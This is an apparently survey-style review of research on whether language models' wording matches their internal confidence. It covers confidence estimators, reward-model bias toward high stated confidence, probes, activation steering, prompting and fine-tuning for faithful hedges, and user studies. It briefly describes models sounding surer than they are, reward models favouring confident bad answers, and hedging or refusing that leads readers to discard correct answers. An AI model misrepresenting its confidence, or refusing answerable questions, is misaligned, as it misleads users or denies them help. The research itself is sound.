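Confidence measures can disagree on a single trace. QwQ-32B was asked whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier court decision, and it correctly answered no after some hesitation. The trace's average assertiveness was 0.57. The model's confidence was 0.68 by DeepConf, 0.73 by RCC and 0.88 by sampling consistency, which gave faithfulness scores of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.62 respectively.

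The estimators disagree partly because of how DeepConf's score is scaled. The raw score has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. They chose 8 to fit the range they saw in early tests, and a different divisor would change every gap between wording and confidence. But scaling can't explain all of the disagreement, because the estimators also rank traces differently. Assertiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf's estimates and only 0.10 with those from sampling consistency.

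The estimators also measure different things. Sampling consistency can assign higher confidence to a short, simple mistake than to a long, careful argument, because the mistake may be easier to reproduce. In a story about a misplaced logbook, QwQ-32B gave a wrong answer after three steps with a sampling-consistency confidence of 1.00, while DeepSeek-R1-8B reached the right answer after 147 steps with a confidence of 0.54.

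These scores aren't comparable with those of Yona and colleagues. Gani and colleagues average only over the range in which a model's confidence falls, because reasoning models rarely have very low confidence and the lower bands would be almost empty. This makes high scores easier to get. If a model's confidence ran from 0.6 to 1 and stayed constant within each trace, the model would score 0.9 by always sounding 80% sure. Scores between 0.66 and 0.78 are therefore weak evidence that wording follows confidence.

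The direction of the mismatch also varies by measure, and is less clear than the usual warnings about overconfident chatbots suggest. Under RCC, 65% of traces sounded less sure than the model was, and 27% sounded surer. Under DeepConf, the figures were 54% and 31%. Under sampling consistency, which needs no arbitrary rescaling, they were almost even, at 46% and 45%.

### Does reasoning help?

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics and science traces. On a set of graduate-level questions, the assertiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, as estimated by RCC, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. The retrained model's traces contained far more hesitation and self-correction.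 Qwen2.5 7B changed in the same way.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same foundations, using six sets of questions, and report better calibration for the reasoning models in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, the reasoning version of the Chinese model GLM-4 had a calibration error of 0.029, against 0.084 for the ordinary version. Its AUROC was 0.777 against 0.675. The two versions were about equally accurate, so the improvement didn't come from knowing more answers. (The published results for QwQ and for Qwen3's reasoning mode are identical to three decimals on every dataset, which may be a copying error, so the count may really rest on five models.)

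The two studies measured different things:

| | Yoon and colleagues | Gani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of confidence | A label that the model chooses after answering, such as "Highly likely" (80–90%) | The tone of each step in the reasoning |
| What they compare it with | Whether the answer is right | Estimates of the model's internal confidence |
| Property tested | Calibration and discrimination | Faithfulness |

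The same model could be unfaithful by Gani and colleagues' measure and well calibrated by Yoon and colleagues'. It might fill its trace with "wait" and "maybe" even at steps it would repeat almost every time, and then choose a final confidence label that matches its chance of being right.

The hesitation may even help the model choose a good label. When Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from one model's traces and asked for its confidence again, its calibration error on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.109. When they instead removed the detours and changes of mind, the error rose to 0.161. So words that exaggerate doubt about a single step may still help the model judge its final answer. However, removing the hedges improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837.

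Yona and colleagues (2026) cite this study as an encouraging sign for faithful wording. It is encouraging in one respect, since a model that chooses accurate labels must have some usable information about its own reliability. But the models were asked to choose those labels, so the study doesn't show that they would use that information in ordinary prose.

The comparison by Gani and colleagues has limits too. It covers only two small models, both trained to imitate another model's traces, and doesn't apply sampling consistency to them. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces doesn't always reduce faithfulness, either. DeepSeek-R1-8B is built on the same base model as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which already reasons in long traces. On a set of very hard expert questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 0.79 under DeepConf and Qwen3-8B only 0.55, because Qwen3-8B sounded much less sure than it was. The effect seems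 to depend on a model's particular training, not on reasoning as such.

### How much of the original finding survives?

These studies support Ghafouri and colleagues' central claim that a model's wording is a poor guide to its confidence. The best support comes from Yona and colleagues, who tested a close relative of the same model, estimated confidence without converting truth scores, and found no hedging without a special prompt. Liu and Cohan extend the result to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and show that the mismatch remains even under a more generous reading of the hedges.

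The size of the mismatch in GPT-4's fact-checks remains uncertain. None of the later studies used political claims or multi-paragraph explanations written for a reader, and the disagreement among estimators suggests that a different confidence score could have produced a correlation well above or below 0.3. The later studies also don't confirm that GPT-4's explanations are generally too assertive. Yona and colleagues found that unhedged answers were too firm whenever the model was unsure, but the traces that Gani and colleagues studied more often sounded too timid, at least when measured by RCC and DeepConf.

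Long texts also remain hard to score. Both 2026 teams checked their judges against human ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues had gathered for 800 texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash, given only a prompt, correlated at 0.68 with those ratings, and Liu and Cohan report that its error was smaller than the fine-tuned GPT-4o scorer's. Gani and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at 0.88 with human judgments on short answers containing standard hedges, but at only 0.63 on the 800 texts.

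The newer results cover only part of what people now use. Liu and Cohan tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Gani and colleagues scored reasoning models' traces but not their final answers, and Yoon and colleagues scored only the labels. So none of these studies measured the faithfulness of the prose answers that reasoning models give after thinking at length. They also did not test any Claude models, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

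## What causes the mismatch, and what reduces it?

A model may sound surer than it is because of the text it first learned from, the people who rated its answers, or a failure to use its own signals of doubt. Researchers know more about what distorts token probabilities and stated percentages than about what makes ordinary prose too firm, and a cause or remedy for one problem may not apply to the other.

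### Training text and human ratings

Yona and colleagues (2026) write that models rarely express doubt unprompted because they are first trained on authoritative internet text. The researchers cite earlier work for this claim but don't test it.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that post-training is not the only cause of the mismatch. It measured the faithfulness of 16 models, including two base models, which have had no post-training, on ten sets of questions. With a plain prompt, the base models scored 0.45 and 0.47 on cMFG, the faithfulness score that weights every band of confidence equally. Their post-trained versions scored 0.51 and 0.52. If post-training alone caused the mismatch, the base models should have scored higher. But neither group did well, since a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

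The same study also contains evidence that post-training contributes to the mismatch. Across question sets, the rank correlation between average assertiveness and average confidence was 0.65 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.09 for the post-trained version. For Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released its intermediate stages, the correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.08 after preference training and was 0.14 at the final stage. These figures compare averages, not single answers, so they are only tentative evidence that preference training weakens the link between wording and confidence.

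Preference training could cause the mismatch if raters like firm answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. Separate groups of people rated the answers' quality, marked their errors and rated their assertiveness. The assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68.

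The researchers checked a sample for errors themselves to see whether firm answers were simply better. They found that tone distorted the paid raters' judgment of the facts. The raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the cautious answers had fewer by the researchers' count.

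The evidence that biased ratings make models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2 13B, which had gone through extensive preference training, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. But the models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a human bias against uncertain language in the datasets used for preference training, which could produce such an effect.

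### Overconfident numbers

Developers usually train a reward model on human preferences and use it to score new answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence. They made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score to each copy, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher stated confidence, even when the answer was bad.

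Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other changes the reward, r, during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

Here, r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the score of an answer that is 1 above average and subtracts 0.8 from the score of one that is 1 below. Both fixes lowered calibration error compared with standard training. On a set of school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7.

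Neither fix requires compiling a list of correct answers, but both depend on how the reward model scores responses. If raters overlook mistakes in assertive answers, a reward model trained on their choices may also fail to penalize those mistakes. The experiments don't show whether a reward model that scores "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 2" also scores "It was 1961" above "I think it was 1961".

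Post-training also affects token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. The average calibration error was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the post-trained ones. The chat format, in which the model answers as an assistant, raised the post-trained models' average to 0.220. The total rise ranged from 0.05 in Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 in Gemma 3 4B.

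The mismatch arises partly because models express more confidence in answers that appear to be their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer in the assistant's turn, the models' stated confidence was 18 points higher on average than when the same answer came from the user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

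The study examines post-training as a whole. Lee cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who examined its stages separately. They attribute overconfidence to training on rewards and found that training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence.

Poor calibration alone can't explain unfaithful wording. If post-training makes a model nearly certain of an answer, stating it without a hedge becomes more faithful, even if the answer is often wrong. Wording is unfaithful only if the model has some doubt that the wording doesn't express.

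### Doubt that does not reach the output

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have a good internal signal of their accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters attempt each question 50 times. They then trained a linear probe to predict the success rate from each model's activations by looking for a direction in activation space along which the rate increases. In Qwen2.5 7B, a question's position along this direction correlated at 0.80 with the model's success rate.

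A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. This suggests that the model's stated confidence depends little on the signal that predicts its success. It isn't evidence that the two conflict, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. They did conflict when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. In a related comparison of the two directions, the similarity fell as low as −0.63 in that case, but reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence.

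The probe uses activations from before the model answers, so, like the probes that Ghosh and colleagues trained, it may mostly detect which questions look hard. That signal would still be useful, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can detect its own errors.

Miao and Ungar studied confidence stated as numbers. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a similar separation in ordinary wording. They compared how doubtful answers sounded with semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. The average correlation was about 0.3 in three small models and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B.

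Refusals make the mismatch look larger than it is. A model that always replies "I don't know" sounds very uncertain, but its semantic entropy is low because its replies all mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 43% of the questions in PopQA, which often ask about obscure facts, and its correlation there was only 0.05.

Ji and colleagues also found a single direction in the activations that controls how doubtful the wording sounds. Adding it makes a model hedge or refuse more, and subtracting it makes the answers firmer. This is the most direct evidence that a model's tone can change separately from its answer, and it suggests a way to reduce the mismatch.

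### Asking the model to reflect

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. In MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues use a strong model such as GPT-4o to write instructions based on metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking. The most effective instructions describe an assistant that is very good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. They add these instructions to the system prompt, which the target model reads before the user's question. The method works on commercial models because it needs no access to their internals.

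Averaged over all ten question sets, MetaFaith raised cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with a plain prompt and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to hedge, with little effect on accuracy. To see whether the talk of metacognition mattered, the researchers also tried instructions without it. These are the PopQA scores with instructions written by GPT-4o:

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging instructions only | With metacognition |
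|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

In three of the four models, most of the gain came from better instructions about hedging. A model that always sounded half sure would match the highest score, 0.75, so some of the improvement may come from hedging more often, whether or not the model is in doubt. The study included no reasoning models.

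### Training on the model's own disagreements

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, changed the model itself. They created training examples in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from the share of its other sampled answers that don't contradict it.
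4. Choose a hedge to match, such as "likely" for 55–70% or "very likely" for 80–90%.
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge included.

They skipped the second step in practice because nearly all the answers made only one claim. The method doesn't require the correct answer. For example, if seven of a model's nine other answers agree that Woody Allen directed a film, its confidence is 78% and the training example uses the phrase "quite likely".

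Creating the data took about 15 hours and training a model took about two and a half, on a single processor. On PopQA, cMFG rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 in three open models. OLMo 2 13B did nearly as well on two other question sets, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy was up to 3.6 percentage points lower than the original model's under the same prompt, and up to 6.9 points lower when the original was told to express uncertainty.

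The resulting prose can be very strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." On PopQA, it described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". This wording improves the faithfulness score because the model had very low confidence in those answers, but a reader would take it as a denial rather than a tentative guess. The accuracy score depends only on whether the right name appears, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would count as correct if Allen was the director. A usable version would need hedges that suit a best guess, such as "I don't know, but it may have been Woody Allen".

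Yona and colleagues also note that the right hedge depends on what the model currently knows, so a fixed set of fine-tuning examples goes out of date as the model changes. Eikema and colleagues create their examples from the model's own answers, which solves the problem for that version, but developers would have to create new ones after further training.

### Steering the activations

Ji and colleagues adjusted the wording while the model was writing. They found the direction that controls doubtful wording by averaging the activations for questions that the model answered doubtfully and subtracting the average for those it answered firmly. For a new question, they compared the semantic entropy with how doubtful the answer sounded. If the entropy was higher, they added the direction to the activations in proportion to the gap. The method never makes wording firmer, so it can't correct an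 answer that sounds too doubtful.

Averaged over three sets of questions, the results were as follows, in percentages of all questions:

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
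| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident errors fell by an average of about 30% relative to their starting rate. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, however, about two thirds of that fall came from the models refusing more questions and so making fewer errors overall. The other third came from the models hedging errors they still made. Some of the effect also came from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction. On one set of trivia questions, a random direction cut Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the chosen direction cut them to 19.0%. The gap was larger on real search queries, where the rate was 26.2% with the chosen direction and 35.2% with a random one.

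Miao and Ungar instead steered the confidence that a model states. Their probe first estimates the model's chance of solving a problem. They then look up the steering strength that should make the model state roughly that number, and apply it in a separate pass in which the model only rates its confidence. On competition mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5 7B. Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures give factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

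The gain is large, but it depends on the probe. Steering makes the model repeat an estimate that the probe has already produced, so a developer could show users the probe's number instead. The reported figures also average 50 steered ratings per problem, which would be expensive in a product. The method changes only a number that the model gives on request, not the wording of its answer.

### The case for hedging

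Models will still make mistakes under all these remedies, and Yona and colleagues defend accepting that. They think models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognizing what they don't know. Reducing errors by declining doubtful questions therefore still means losing many correct answers, 52% of them in their simulation.

The simulated model's AUROC was near the bottom of the 0.70–0.85 range they found in studies of factual questions. At 0.85, the model would discard about 28% of its correct answers. That share drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which no method they reviewed had reached on such questions.

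Hedging lets a model keep those answers. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. It can withhold all 100, or give them all and say it is unsure. Yona and colleagues also consider faithful hedging more achievable than error-free answers, because the model only has to match its words to its own confidence, not to the facts.

Both they and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model would still make confident errors. Readers would get no warning of these errors, though this is where a warning would help most.

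A model might also learn to imitate doubt, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person, without using any signal about its own answer. Yona and colleagues call for tests that change the model's internal state and check whether its wording changes too. A simpler test would ask equally obscure questions several times each and check whether the model hedges only on those where its answers disagree.

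Developers may worry that users prefer decisive answers, and Hosking and colleagues' ratings suggest that they do. Yona and colleagues reply that they are concerned with facts, not creative writing, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging everything else. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers in 83% of comparisons, but the other answers came from a model that had also been asked to hedge, so the result doesn't show that people prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

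A deeper problem is that hedging leaves readers to decide whether to trust an answer. Someone who accepts all 100 hedged answers gets 40 errors, and someone who ignores them loses 60 right answers. Hedging avoids the drawback of withholding answers only if readers check the doubtful ones, or at least treat them differently from the rest.

### What readers do with hedges

Hedges that match a model's confidence can help readers judge its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) examined how much confidence people had in answers from three models. When the researchers selected explanations whose style matched the model's confidence, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy than it was with the models' usual explanations. People were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

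The benefit of hedging depends on which statements are hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the AI contributions they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones barely changed.

No real system has that knowledge, so the researchers also used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to place hedges. About 69% of these hedges fell on errors. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for hedged errors and from 87% to 49% for hedged correct contributions. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment can't establish how large the harm is. If the pattern is real, though, hedges lead readers to discard good answers, much as an overcautious model would.

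Other ways of showing uncertainty have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and made numerical estimates with a model's help. A standing disclaimer and highlighting uncertain words both reduced overreliance in some settings, but neither generally helped people judge when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people grew more confident after relying on it badly.

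*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, as did marking the relations within an answer. Marking relations also led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the uncertainty markings instead of checking.
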